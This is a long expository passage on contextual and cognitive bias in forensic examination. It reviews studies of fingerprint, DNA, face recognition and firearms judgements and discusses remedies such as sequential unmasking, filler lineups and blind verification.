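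DNA analysis also requires judgment when a sample contains DNA from several people, because the analyst has to decide which signals are real and which belong together. Dror and Hampikian (2011) took a mixture from a real rape case. The original analysts knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain, and they had concluded that a second suspect could not be excluded as a contributor. The researchers gave the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Twelve excluded the second suspect, four called the result inconclusive and only one agreed with the original conclusion.

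The plea bargain probably had something to do with this, but the study doesn't prove that it did. The original analysts worked in a different laboratory, and nobody randomly assigned them to hear about the plea bargain. The 17 also disagreed among themselves without any context, so differences between analysts could explain some of the gap.

### Faces

Two experiments from 2025 used random assignment and many more people, although none of those people were professional examiners.

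In the study of simulated facial recognition searches, 149 members of the public compared a photograph of a criminal with three candidates whom software had supposedly found, all of them innocent lookalikes. For one crime, the researchers randomly assigned descriptions to the candidates, saying that one had committed similar crimes, another had been in prison when this crime happened, and the third had served in the military. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man linked to similar crimes, 26% chose the man said to have been in prison, and 23% chose the military man.

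A record of similar crimes is at least weak evidence of guilt, so it could be reasonable for these participants to consider it. But 22 people chose a man who was in prison at the time of the robbery and could not have committed it. The researchers suspect that inattentive participants noticed the word for prison but missed the date, and so took his alibi as a hint of guilt. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check. The researchers had planned to exclude the rest but kept everyone.

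For another crime, each candidate came with a random confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. On average, people rated the faces' similarity at 4.2 out of 7 when the score was highest and 3.2 when it was lowest. The scores had no effect on whom people picked, and each candidate got about a third of the choices. An irrelevant cue can therefore change someone's impression of the evidence without changing their conclusion. It is unclear why the prison record had a larger effect than the scores, because the two tasks used different faces, and the candidates were Black in one and White in the other.

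In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) tested 195 people on 36 short videos of a man walking down a corridor. After each video, participants read that a "super-recognizer", a person with exceptional face recognition ability, had said the next photograph matched the man, that one had said it didn't, or that no super-recognizer had seen it. Participants then judged the photograph themselves. They were right about 83% of the time when the super-recognizer's reported judgment was correct, about 75% when it was wrong, and between 79% and 82% when no super-recognizer had seen the photograph.

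The statements were correct exactly half the time, so their true likelihood ratio was 1. The participants didn't know that, and a real super-recogniser's opinion would be worth something, so it was not clearly irrational for participants to defer to the statements, even though doing so led them to repeat other people's mistakes.

Curley and colleagues go further than their data allow when they also conclude that being good with faces does not protect people from this influence. Only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser. Scores on the ability test also did not predict overall accuracy in the experiment, so the test is little use for showing whether people who are better at the task resist bias.

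### The wider record

Cooper and Meterko's (2019) systematic review, as quoted by Curley and colleagues, found that 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines showed an influence of confirmation bias (the tendency to find what one expects). Nine of 11 studies found that information about the suspect or the crime affected examiners' conclusions. All four studies of knowing a previous examiner's decision also found an effect, as did all four studies of how examiners use the known sample, which is the part that went wrong in Green's comparison.

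Given this broad record, the effect is very likely real. But the number of studies does not show how large the effect is, and journals are more likely to publish an experiment that finds a bias than one that does not.

In the best-known null result, Hall and Player (2008) asked 70 fingerprint experts to compare a poor-quality print with a suspect's, and told some that the case was a forgery and others that it was a murder. The experts given the murder more often said that the details had affected them, but the two groups' conclusions did not differ reliably. The experts knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual. A simpler explanation is that a murder, though more upsetting than a forgery, gives no hint about whether this suspect left the print, as a confession would. The result is therefore good evidence that the seriousness of a crime has little effect on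 examiners' conclusions, but weaker evidence about information that favours one answer.

Context does not always push experts into false matches either. Langenburg and colleagues found that it made them more cautious.

### Why ambiguous evidence is most at risk

Context seems to bias conclusions most when the material is unclear. Dror and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which an emotional story made university students more likely to see a match, but only when the prints were ambiguous. The National Institute of Justice's *Does Contextual Information Affect Expert Opinions?* (2006) likewise reports that context did not persuade people that prints matched when they clearly did not. Other researchers have found stronger effects for difficult fingerprints than for easier ones, for distorted bite marks than for pristine ones, and for inconclusive lie-detector charts than for conclusive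 ones.

Irrelevant information could do more harm in ambiguous cases even if it influences examiners equally in every case. Suppose an examiner unintentionally treats a confession as favouring a match by 5 to 1. If the ridges favour a non-match by 1,000 to 1, the confession reduces that to 200 to 1 and the conclusion stays the same. If the ridges favour a non-match by only 2 to 1, the confession turns that into 2.5 to 1 for a match. The extra harm in ambiguous cases therefore does not by itself show that context distorts what examiners see.

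The Mayfield case was worse than a nudge, because Green's reading of the print itself changed. Ambiguity makes this kind of change easier too, since a clear ridge ending is hard to see as a split but a blurred one can be read as either. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) calls this room for discretion "forensic degrees of freedom" and argues that more of it gives bias more opportunity. An examiner who rereads five blurred features as matching a suspect's print will then sincerely report strong evidence, and nobody who sees only the finished chart will know that the case had been close.

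The evidence on ambiguity is mixed. Curley and colleagues showed half of their participants sharp video and the other half the same video at low resolution. With sharp video, accuracy was about 6 percentage points lower after a wrong statement than after a correct one. With low-resolution video, it was about 9 or 10 points lower. A larger drop with low-resolution video was expected, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

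### Why examiners do not notice

Kukucka, Kassin, Zapf and Dror surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries for *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (2017). About 71% agreed that cognitive bias was a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole, 52% agreed that it was a concern in their own field, and only 26% thought it influenced their own judgements. Psychologists call the tendency to see less bias in oneself than in others the bias blind spot. Many examiners also believed they could overcome bias by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing.

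The examiners probably aren't being dishonest. Dror explains that people rely on expectations to decide what to attend to and how to interpret it, mostly automatically and without awareness. To an examiner influenced by a confession, the ridges simply look more alike. If so, examiners can't resist the bias through willpower because they don't notice it, and Dror adds that trying to suppress a bias can even strengthen it. Four of the five experts who received the false Mayfield label changed their answers, even though they had been told to ignore the context.

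Experience doesn't obviously protect examiners from the effects of irrelevant information. In the one direct comparison of experts and novices cited in the facial recognition study, it affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as it affected students. Practice improves judgement when people find out whether they were right, and examiners rarely do. Examiners also see irrelevant information often. Dror cites research in which fingerprint experts received information about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time.

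Examiners' own sense of whether they were influenced is also unreliable. Hall and Player's experts reported an effect that did not show up in their conclusions, while most of the examiners in the survey reported no effect on themselves. To know whether context has changed their reading, examiners need a record of their earlier reading to compare it with. Green had such a record in the seven points he encoded for the database search, but he told investigators that he habitually ignored it once he began a comparison, so that he could look at the print from a new perspective.

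## What should an examiner be shown, and in what order?

Examiners can't reliably notice or resist the influence of irrelevant information, so reformers have concentrated on controlling what examiners see. A laboratory can withhold some information entirely, or only until the examiner has recorded a first reading. Either way, someone has to decide what the examiner needs to know.

### Task relevance

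In 2015, the US National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the Justice Department, defined information as task-relevant if it helps an examiner draw conclusions from the assigned physical evidence by correctly applying an accepted method. It classed all other information as task-irrelevant, even if it is true and matters to the wider case, and urged examiners not to rely on it.

Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, uses the likelihood ratio to define task-relevance. A fact is task-relevant if learning it changes how probable the observed patterns are, either when the samples come from the same source or when they come from different sources.

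An examiner should know if a latent print came from a curved bottle, because curved surfaces distort prints, and a difference that would count heavily against a match on flat glass counts for less on a curved surface. Thompson's other examples include a shoe that the police collected six months after the crime, which will have worn since, and a signature whose writer may have been drunk.

A confession fails the test. Whether the suspect or someone else left the print, the confession doesn't change how likely the ridges are to look alike. The likelihood ratio for the ridges therefore stays the same, and the confession changes only the odds that the suspect left the print before anyone looks at the ridges. The same is true of a criminal record, or of another examiner's match between the suspect and a different print from the scene.

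### Counting a confession twice

The main reason to hide a true and useful fact from an expert is that the court will hear it anyway.

Suppose the ridges in a fingerprint favour the suspect as the source by 10 to 1 and a confession favours the same conclusion by 5 to 1. If neither has influenced the other, together they favour it by 50 to 1. A court that started with odds of 1 to 20 should end with odds of 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 71%.

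Suppose the examiner has heard about the confession, includes it without saying so, and reports 50. The court takes the 50 as the strength of the ridges alone and multiplies by 5 again for the confession. That makes 250, which raises the court's odds to 12.5 to 1, a probability of 93%. This error occurs even though nobody has lied and the two pieces of evidence together justify the examiner's own belief.

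The court could correct for this by dividing by 5, but only if it knew what the examiner had done. An examiner whom the confession influenced unconsciously can't tell the court. A judge might also exclude the confession because the police had coerced it. The jury would then never hear it, but it would still affect the verdict through the fingerprint report.

An examiner who uses the other evidence in a case can become more likely to reach the right conclusion while making the court more likely to reach the wrong one. Thompson and others call this general problem the criminalist's paradox.

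### Thompson's model of a shifting threshold

Most American examiners report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result rather than a likelihood ratio, so they have to decide how much similarity is enough. Thompson's model shows what happens if a confession lowers that threshold.

He based the model on a large accuracy test of fingerprint examiners by Ulery and colleagues. The model treats the similarity an examiner perceives as a number. For prints from different sources, the numbers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For prints from the same source, the mean is 3.52 and the standard deviation is 1.54, so the two curves overlap. The examiners behaved as if they called anything above 2.97 an identification, anything below 1.21 an exclusion, and anything in between inconclusive.

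Thompson calculates that, with those thresholds, an identification is about 500 times as likely for prints from the same source as for prints from different sources. (The parameters he lists give a figure closer to 430, but this doesn't affect his argument.) Lowering the identification threshold to 2.75 roughly halves this likelihood ratio, and lowering it to 2 reduces it to just under 40. The examiner was already identifying most of the true matches, so a lower threshold can't add many correct identifications, but it greatly increases the rate of false ones, which was close to zero. The court can't see this change in the likelihood ratio, because the examiner reports an "identification" in each case.

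Thompson then adds an imaginary court with one eyewitness, who identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if the witness and the examiner both identify the suspect. If the witness identifies the suspect but the examiner finds the prints inconclusive, it convicts half the time. Otherwise it acquits. With thresholds of 3 and 1.25, close to those in the accuracy test, the court convicts 62.4% of guilty suspects and 1.6% of innocent ones. When both thresholds fall by one standard deviation, it convicts 74.4% of the guilty and 6.3% of the innocent.

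Most of this rise in false convictions depends on how the court treats inconclusive results. If only the identification threshold fell, from 3 to 2, Thompson's figures imply that the court would convict about 1.9% of innocent suspects. The rest of the rise occurs because the examiner also becomes reluctant to exclude people and the court convicts half of those the witness picked out. Lowering both thresholds in the model is reasonable, since an examiner who has heard a confession may well hesitate to exclude the suspect. But a court that acquitted after every inconclusive result would convict only about 0.04% of innocent suspects with the higher thresholds and 0.7% with the lower ones, which is still a large relative increase, but from a much smaller base. Thompson says he doesn't offer the model's conviction rates as estimates for real courts.

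Some evidence suggests that examiners' thresholds differ. Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025), in *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, gave 56 working examiners a set of borderline comparisons. Examiners who reported more stress, or a stronger need for definite answers, made more identifications. This is only a correlation, and stress is not the same as hearing about a confession. In each of the 14 main pairs, both prints came from the same source, so the extra identifications were correct and the results don't measure how many false ones the same examiners would make.

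An examiner who reports a likelihood ratio, as many in Europe do, has no threshold to shift. Thompson thinks this might reduce the bias but points out that knowing about a confession could still raise the examiner's estimate of the ratio. He therefore recommends that laboratories worried about contextual bias consider blinding examiners whether or not they report likelihood ratios.

### The case for context

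Some researchers think the worry about context goes too far. In a section headed "Bias does not equal error", the Open University's *CSI* argues that prints from a crime scene are more likely than not to match the suspect's. If so, an examiner's expectation of a match will usually be correct. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) raises a statistical version of the argument. Statisticians often use biased estimators on purpose, because these estimators tend to give estimates closer to the true value.

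These are good arguments about how often an examiner will be right, but a court needs reports that help it distinguish suspects who left the print from those who didn't. If most suspects did leave the print, an examiner who declared a match every time would usually be right, but the reports would be worthless as evidence because every suspect would get the same result.

Thompson's own model gives the defenders of context better support. He scores a correct verdict as +1, the acquittal of a guilty person as −1 and the conviction of an innocent person as −10. If only 10% of suspects are guilty, the highest thresholds give the best total. If 90% are guilty, the lowest thresholds do best, scoring 49 against 15 for the highest. An examiner who correctly judged that the rest of the case was strong could therefore improve verdicts overall by accepting a weaker resemblance.

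Thompson doubts that examiners could do this well. They hear about the rest of the case from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, and weighing it isn't their job. The few innocent people among many guilty suspects would also face a greater risk of conviction, which a legal system might refuse to accept whatever the total score. He says examiners who shift their thresholds should at least disclose it. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) presents his analysis as proof that lower thresholds can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. The analysis does show this, but it doesn't prove that context makes verdicts worse on balance. In the model, context makes them better on balance when most suspects are guilty.

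Forensic pathologists have more reason to see contextual information than fingerprint examiners do. A fall from a balcony can cause much the same injuries whether the person jumped, slipped or was pushed, so a pathologist who has to say which it was needs to know about the scene. But context can mislead pathologists too. Dror gives the example of a child who dies in the care of the mother's boyfriend. A pathologist who has seen more homicides in such cases may call this death a homicide, but call a death from identical injuries in a relative's care an accident.

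Much of this disagreement is about the pathologist's task. If the task is to say how well the injuries fit a fall, the caregiver's identity is irrelevant. If it is to say whether the child was murdered, somebody has to combine the injuries with the other evidence. The pathologist could do that, but the report should then list the evidence used, so that a court doesn't count it again.

The fingerprint researcher Christophe Champod has criticised the field's focus on bias, and bias is certainly not the only problem. Hiding a confession doesn't help an examiner judge how much ten matching minutiae are worth, and an examiner who knows nothing about the case can still overrate them.

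### Linear sequential unmasking

A laboratory can withhold a confession from a fingerprint examiner, but the examiner has to see the suspect's print eventually. That print is task-relevant, but it can also bias how the examiner reads the latent print. Sequential unmasking addresses this by controlling the order in which the examiner sees the two prints.

Krane and colleagues proposed the method in 2008 for interpreting DNA. The analyst examines and documents the trace from the crime scene before seeing the reference material, which is the known sample from the suspect. Afterwards, the analyst may change the first interpretation without limit, as long as they record the changes.

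Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, a letter whose other signatories include Krane, thought this too permissive. A record of the changes does not stop bias from causing them. It "only makes that possibility more transparent". They proposed linear sequential unmasking, which adds confidence ratings and limits on later changes. A fingerprint examination would go roughly like this:

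1. The examiner studies the latent print alone.
2. The examiner marks its features and records a level of confidence in each, perhaps with green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable.
3. If many features are doubtful, the laboratory may ask several examiners to read the print independently and then agree on a reading.
4. The examiner sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
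5. The examiner logs every change to the first reading and keeps within limits on what may change.

The letter suggests several limits without settling on one. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or the share of the analysis that can be changed. It could let examiners add features but not remove them. Or it could make the limit depend on confidence, so that an examiner may revise a tentative reading fairly freely, but changing a confident one either triggers a blind review by a colleague or isn't allowed.

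A cap on changes can block justified changes as well as unjustified ones. As conceded in the letter, the suspect's print might alert the examiner to a real oversight, and an examiner who had used up the permitted changes could not correct it. Allowing only additions can still permit unjustified changes. It would not have stopped the FBI's examiner from adding minutiae that fitted only Mayfield's print.

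The limit based on confidence makes the most sense. Under Bayes' rule, modest evidence can overturn a tentative reading but not a confident one, so a confident reading that reverses as soon as the examiner sees the suspect's print deserves scrutiny. A ban on such reversals would also preserve confident mistakes, so a blind review seems better.

A reviewer still has to interpret the log with care. If every change makes the latent print look more like the suspect's, the examiner could have reasoned circularly, or the suspect could have left the print, in which case genuine corrections would tend to go the same way. The confidence ratings help because they show whether the examiner was already unsure of the features they later changed.

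The same order can help outside the laboratory. Dror recommends that jurors hear an audio recording before they read a transcript of it, because the transcript influences what they hear. He also says that someone watching video of a crime should be asked whether they recognise anyone, rather than whether they recognise a particular suspect.

### Ranking the rest of the information

Linear sequential unmasking suits examiners who compare a trace with a reference sample, but crime scene investigators and pathologists often have nothing to compare. Dror and Kukucka therefore published an expanded version in 2021, which they intended for any forensic discipline and for reducing noise as well as bias. It ranks information by three properties:

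- Biasing power is how strongly the information might incline an examiner towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little room it leaves for different people to interpret it differently.
- Relevance is how essential it is to the examination.

The examiner should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a pathologist should therefore examine the body before considering anything else.

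Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) rated common kinds of information on scales from 1 to 5 in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*. They reversed two of the scales so that a high score always counts against showing the information early.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
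| Suspect's sample, for comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision on the same material | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Verified alibi | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The crime scene sample comes first. The suspect's sample is biasing but necessary, so it comes later. The examiner shouldn't see the confession at all. The database rankings are harder to place, and the scores alone don't determine how to weigh one property against another.

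The ratings are also less well supported than they look. For the alibi, Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite only the small experiment with false confessions and alibis, whose result could easily be due to chance. For the confession, they cite studies of polygraph examiners and of novices comparing handwriting, but none involving fingerprints.

### The case manager and the worksheet

Someone has to read the case file to decide what is irrelevant. If the examiner does it, the filtering comes too late, because an examiner can't judge a confession to be irrelevant without learning that the suspect confessed.

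Some laboratories could give this job to a case manager, who receives everything and passes on only what the examiner needs. The case manager would tell the examiner that the print came from a curved bottle but withhold the confession. Quigley-McBride and colleagues think the expanded procedure works best with this kind of triage. They also want someone to screen messages to the examiner, since even an innocuous conversation with the police can reveal too much.

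A case manager can make mistakes too. If they hold back the fact that the bottle was curved, the examiner may not know to ask about it. A case manager also can't filter out context that is part of the evidence. A handwriting examiner who studies a threatening letter will probably read the threat, and a blood pattern may reveal how violent the crime was.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues made a worksheet that gives laboratories a practical way to start. According to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, analysts record which sources of information guided their analysis and when they considered each one. They also rate each item for biasing power, objectivity and relevance. A later reviewer can use the worksheet to see whether an examiner recorded a conclusion before or after hearing about a confession, although it can't make the examiner forget the confession.

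### Does changing the order work?

Two experiments have directly tested the order of information. In both, irrelevant information influenced the final judgement just as much when it came later.

In *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), 308 people, most with no experience of assessing offenders, applied a risk scale to a fictional man imprisoned for rape. The scale predicts reoffending from facts such as age at release and criminal record. The researchers then told them that the correct result was a below-average risk and asked whether their own assessment would be higher, lower or the same.

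Some participants also read details that the scale didn't need, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim. Of the people who never saw these details, 48% departed from the scale's result, almost always by rating the man as more dangerous. The figure was 76% among those who saw the details before using the scale and 72% among those who saw them afterwards. The data favoured the hypothesis that sequencing had no benefit over the hypothesis that it helped by a factor of about 7.5. This factor fell to 2.75 after the researchers excluded people who had used the scale incorrectly.

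Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the expanded procedure calls for excluding irrelevant information, not showing it late. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that excluding it is often impossible in psychological assessment, because experts have little guidance on what counts as relevant and German law requires them to assess each offender's individual circumstances. So the experiment tested a weakened version of the procedure, but it may be the only version that some professions can use.

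The critics also complained that real experts don't learn the correct score. This is a serious problem because delaying biasing information is mainly meant to protect the first step, and the researchers gave everyone the right answer to that step before asking for the final judgement. Any benefit from more accurate scoring therefore had little chance of showing up.

The paper's data contain a hint of such a benefit. Of the people who read the irrelevant details before using the scale, 68% used it correctly, compared with 79% of those who used it before seeing the details or never saw them. The researchers didn't set out to make this comparison, so the difference could easily be a fluke.

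The other experiment does not support the hint. In *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 participants scored a victim's statement on four standard criteria and then judged whether it was credible. Contextual information had no effect on their scores, even when they saw it first. It strongly biased their final judgement, and showing it later did not reduce the bias.

Neither experiment tested the procedure's original use, in which a trained examiner reads a trace before seeing the suspect's sample. They do suggest that an early reading won't protect a later judgement made once the biasing information is known. A laboratory that wants an assessment free of that influence should therefore keep the examiner's earlier reading and report it separately.

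### Hiding the suspect among known non-matches

Another approach, the filler-control method, keeps the examiner from knowing which print is the suspect's. The examiner compares the latent print with several others, one from the suspect and the rest from people known to be innocent, like the fillers in a police line-up. An examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed may still expect a match, but won't know which print is the suspect's.

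The fillers also expose mistakes that would go unnoticed in ordinary casework, because a match to a filler is certainly false. Supporters of the method hoped this feedback would make examiners less overconfident.

Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, tested this on 347 undergraduates and then on 105 forensic science students. Each participant judged eight latent prints, four of which matched the suspect's. Some participants compared each print only with the suspect's. Others also saw three similar-looking filler prints, and learned of their mistake whenever they chose a filler.

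Among the forensic science students, the fillers reduced false matches to innocent suspects from 29.9% to 9.7%, but also reduced correct matches to guilty suspects from 66.5% to 44.9%. When nothing matched, students said so 37.2% of the time with fillers and 70.1% of the time without them.

When the suspect was innocent, students using fillers declared a match to somebody about 63% of the time, roughly twice as often as the others. False accusations fell, not because these students were more cautious, but because most of their mistaken matches were to fillers, who were in no danger of prosecution.

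The feedback didn't reduce overconfidence either. In both experiments, people using fillers were more overconfident than the others about the matches they declared, and the gap showed no sign of narrowing as they went along. This may be because picking from four similar prints is harder, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks.

Even so, the fillers made a match to the suspect more trustworthy. When the undergraduates were at least 91% confident in such a match, they were right 92.6% of the time with fillers and 75.3% without. The forensic science students showed a similar gap (91.7% with fillers and 66.7% without), but it was not statistically significant in that smaller group.

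Only two of the 105 forensic science students had ever worked as fingerprint examiners, and 45% had no fingerprint training before the experiment's short video. Professionals would probably choose fillers much less often. Rath and colleagues also gave participants no confession or other biasing context, so their results don't show how well fillers protect against it. With fillers, however, a finding that nothing matched became weaker evidence of innocence, which would matter to an innocent suspect.

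## What does a second examiner catch, blind or not?

Hiding information from examiners doesn't prevent every wrong conclusion, so laboratories often have a second examiner check the first one's work. In non-blind verification, the second examiner knows what the first concluded, as everyone who checked the Mayfield identification did. In blind verification, the second examiner examines the same evidence without knowing the first one's conclusion. According to *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, verification of fingerprint identifications is standard practice, but it is usually non-blind.

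The Houston Forensic Science Center uses both blind and non-blind second examiners for firearms evidence, the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. The second examiner can normally read the first one's notes and conclusions, but about once a month managers hide them. If the two examiners then disagree, they discuss the evidence, and if they still can't agree, a third examines it independently.

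### When the checker knows the answer

*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework* (Mattijssen et al., 2020) compares blind and non-blind review in real Dutch firearms cases. According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, the examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence for 42.3% of conclusions under blind review and 12.5% under non-blind review. The odds of disagreement were therefore about five times higher when the second examiner was blind (about 0.73 versus 0.14).

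This effect is large, but it doesn't show that blind reviewers caught more errors. Scurich and Albright (2026) point out in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that nobody knew the true answers in these cases. Some of the extra disagreements could have been the second examiner's mistakes. Many may also have been differences of degree, since the examiners were judging how strong the evidence was.

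It can be rational for a reviewer to defer to a colleague, but the reviewer's agreement then adds less than an independent opinion would, as with the chemist who forwarded another chemist's view.

Knowing the first conclusion reduced disagreement more when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second, such as permission to testify in court. Higher-status examiners' proposed conclusions also had about 2.5 times the odds of becoming final. These examiners may have been better at the job, which the study couldn't check. If they weren't, blind review solves only part of the problem, because it protects the second reading but not the discussion that follows.

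Houston's records suggest a similar difference. The two examiners reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 blind verifications (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). In the laboratory's mock firearms cases, the second examiner could usually see the first conclusion. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) found only one documented consultation over a difference in conclusions in those cases between 2018 and mid-2021. The two figures come from different cases, however, and the examiners knew when a verification was blind, which may have made them more critical.

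### Experts who became more cautious

Knowing a colleague's answer doesn't always lead an examiner to agree with it. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, asked fingerprint specialists to verify comparisons. A control group received no context. A second group received a report that suggested conclusions. A third group received conclusions and case details from an internationally recognised fingerprint expert, who pretended the case was his own.

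The specialists who received the context gave significantly fewer definite conclusions than the control group, and significantly fewer wrong ones. When the researchers ran a similar experiment with novices, the suggestions influenced them more and tended to lead them into mistakes, especially when the suggested answer was wrong.

An examiner who answers "inconclusive" more often will make fewer errors and also fewer correct identifications, so the specialists' lower error count doesn't mean the context helped them read the prints.

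The result is hard to reconcile with the Dutch one. If seeing a colleague's firm conclusion had made the Dutch reviewers more cautious, they would have disagreed with it more often, but they disagreed less often. Perhaps a famous stranger's conclusions made the specialists more cautious than a colleague's would have. Someone who looks only for movement towards a suggested answer will miss this kind of influence.

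### How often examiners disagree with themselves

Two examiners would sometimes disagree even if nothing had influenced either of them, because one examiner doesn't always give the same answer twice. *Repeatability and Reproducibility*, a study by researchers at the FBI and the research organisation Noblis, measured this by giving each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had judged about seven months earlier. Nobody told the examiners that they had seen the prints before, and the researchers designed the test to minimise bias.

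The examiners repeated 236 of their 265 correct identifications (89.1%), withdrew 20 and reversed 9, declaring that the prints came from different fingers. They repeated 90.1% of their exclusions, and none of the 470 correct exclusions became an identification. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive" or a similar non-answer. Three of the five experts who received the false Mayfield label changed from match to non-match, a change that noise rarely produces.

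Examiners repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated as easy or of medium difficulty, but only 69% of those they had rated as difficult.

This baseline affects what anyone can infer from a changed conclusion. Suppose an examiner withdraws an identification after talking to a detective, and that examiners influenced by a detective withdraw 60% of their identifications. On an easy pair, noise alone would produce a withdrawal 8% of the time, so a withdrawal is 7.5 times as likely with influence as with noise alone. On a difficult pair, noise would produce one 31% of the time, so a withdrawal is only about twice as likely with influence. Irrelevant information seems to do the most damage on ambiguous prints, but a change of mind on those prints is also the weakest evidence of influence. An overseer who wants to blame a manager's message for an AI analyst's reversal needs a similar baseline,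 preferably from equally difficult cases.

The seven-month gap probably wasn't the main cause of the inconsistency. Some examiners had judged the same latent print twice within the original test, typically about a week apart. They repeated 92.2% of their decisions about whether the print had enough detail for an identification, compared with 89.7% after seven months.

### Errors that two examiners share

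A second examiner can catch only errors they don't also make. In the original test, five examiners made six false identifications between them. Other examiners compared the same six pairs 143 times and made none. An independent check should therefore catch most mistakes like these. It might not have caught the Mayfield error, because a blind examiner would have seen the same coincidental resemblance.

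False exclusions were much more common. The 72 examiners wrongly excluded the true source in 8.8% of comparisons of matching prints. When they saw 226 of these errors again, they repeated 30.1% of them. The researchers estimated from the original test that a different examiner would have made the same error 19% of the time and contradicted it the other 81%. (Nobody actually verified anyone's work. The estimate treats examiners who had judged the same prints separately as if one were checking the other.)

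The share of matching pairs that both examiners wrongly exclude is

first examiner's error rate × chance that the second makes the same error

| Who checks the exclusion | Chance of the same error | Matching pairs still wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who makes identical errors | 100% | 8.8% |
| The same examiner, months later | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| A different examiner, blind | 19% | 1.7% |
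| Someone whose errors are fully independent | 8.8% | 0.8% |

A blind check by a different person thus removes most of the errors but leaves about twice as many as independence would. Calling two examiners independent because they haven't spoken is a mistake, since the same difficult prints can mislead both. (Two AI models can share errors for reasons of their own.)

The false exclusions in the original test were spread over about half of the matching pairs. Suppose the other half never misled anyone and each pair in the harder half misled 17.6% of examiners, for an average of 8.8% across all matching pairs. If the first examiner wrongly excludes a pair, it must be from the harder half, so the second examiner has a 17.6% chance of making the same error. This is close to the observed 19%, even though the example assumes no contact between the examiners.

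A different examiner caught errors better than the original examiner did when rechecking the work months later, partly because some examiners made far more false exclusions than others. Whoever checks an error-prone examiner's work is likely to be more accurate than that examiner.

The 1.7% figure also holds only if every disagreement is resolved correctly. If the higher-status examiner tends to win the discussion, some of the errors that blind verification exposes will go uncorrected.

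Blind verification also calls many correct conclusions into question. Other examiners reproduced only 55% of the identifications that the first examiners had rated as difficult, although nearly all the identifications in the test were correct. A laboratory that adopts blind verification should expect to spend much of its time on disagreements in which the first examiner was right.

Laboratories also tend to check the conclusions that are least often wrong. They routinely verify identifications, but some don't verify exclusions. In the original test, examiners made false identifications in 0.1% of comparisons of non-matching prints and false exclusions in 7.5% of comparisons of matching ones. Giving priority to identifications is understandable, because a false identification can convict an innocent person. But a false exclusion can let a guilty person go or hide the evidence that someone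 else was at the scene, and the FBI and Noblis researchers recommend blind verification for exclusions too.

### The case against non-blind verification

Scurich and Albright want laboratories to abandon non-blind verification. They call it "worse than ineffective" to the extent that it makes it look as if several examiners reached the same conclusion independently.

In one of their examples, a commercial proficiency test in 2023, examiners compared four bullets with bullets from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. One of the four came from an obviously different type of gun. For the other three, 19.2% of the answers were false identifications. One examiner who made this mistake explained that a colleague, knowing his conclusion, had verified it and agreed "without any further discussion".

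In Rhode Island in 2024, three examiners matched cartridge cases whose basic features showed they could not have come from the same gun. Scientific American reports that the examiners concentrated on the few markings that lined up and overlooked the obvious differences, and that non-blind verification made the problem worse. An outside expert found the error.

These cases show that non-blind reviewers can approve bad errors, but not how often they do. The argument about apparent independence is stronger, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a blind reviewer agrees with 80% of correct exclusions and 19% of wrong ones. Agreement is then about four times as likely when the exclusion is correct as when it is wrong. If knowing the first answer makes the odds of agreement five times higher, as in the Dutch study, the reviewer agrees with about 95% of correct exclusions and 54% of wrong ones, and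 the ratio falls below 2. A court that treated this agreement as an independent opinion would give it more than twice the weight it deserves.

On the same assumptions, the non-blind reviewer would still contradict 46% of false exclusions, reducing the error rate from 8.8% to about 4.8%. This estimate applies a figure from Dutch firearms cases to American fingerprints, so it is only an illustration. But the Dutch non-blind reviewers did dispute one conclusion in eight, so non-blind review probably isn't useless, though it does the most harm when people mistake it for a blind check.

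Scurich and Albright also go a little too far when they say there is no legitimate reason for a reviewer to know the first conclusion. A reviewer who reads the first examiner's notes might find a skipped step or a mislabelled item. The reviewer could still read the notes after recording a blind conclusion, much as in linear sequential unmasking.

They are right that blind verification also needs more research. The only study they know of on verification in firearms work is the Dutch one, which didn't measure accuracy. For fingerprints, *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, by Gardner, Kelley and Pan, surveyed 198 examiners who had just taken a commercial test and found that verification was "largely ineffective in reducing errors". The test used high-quality prints and the examiners found it relatively easy, so there may have been few errors for a verifier to catch.

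### Tests disguised as casework

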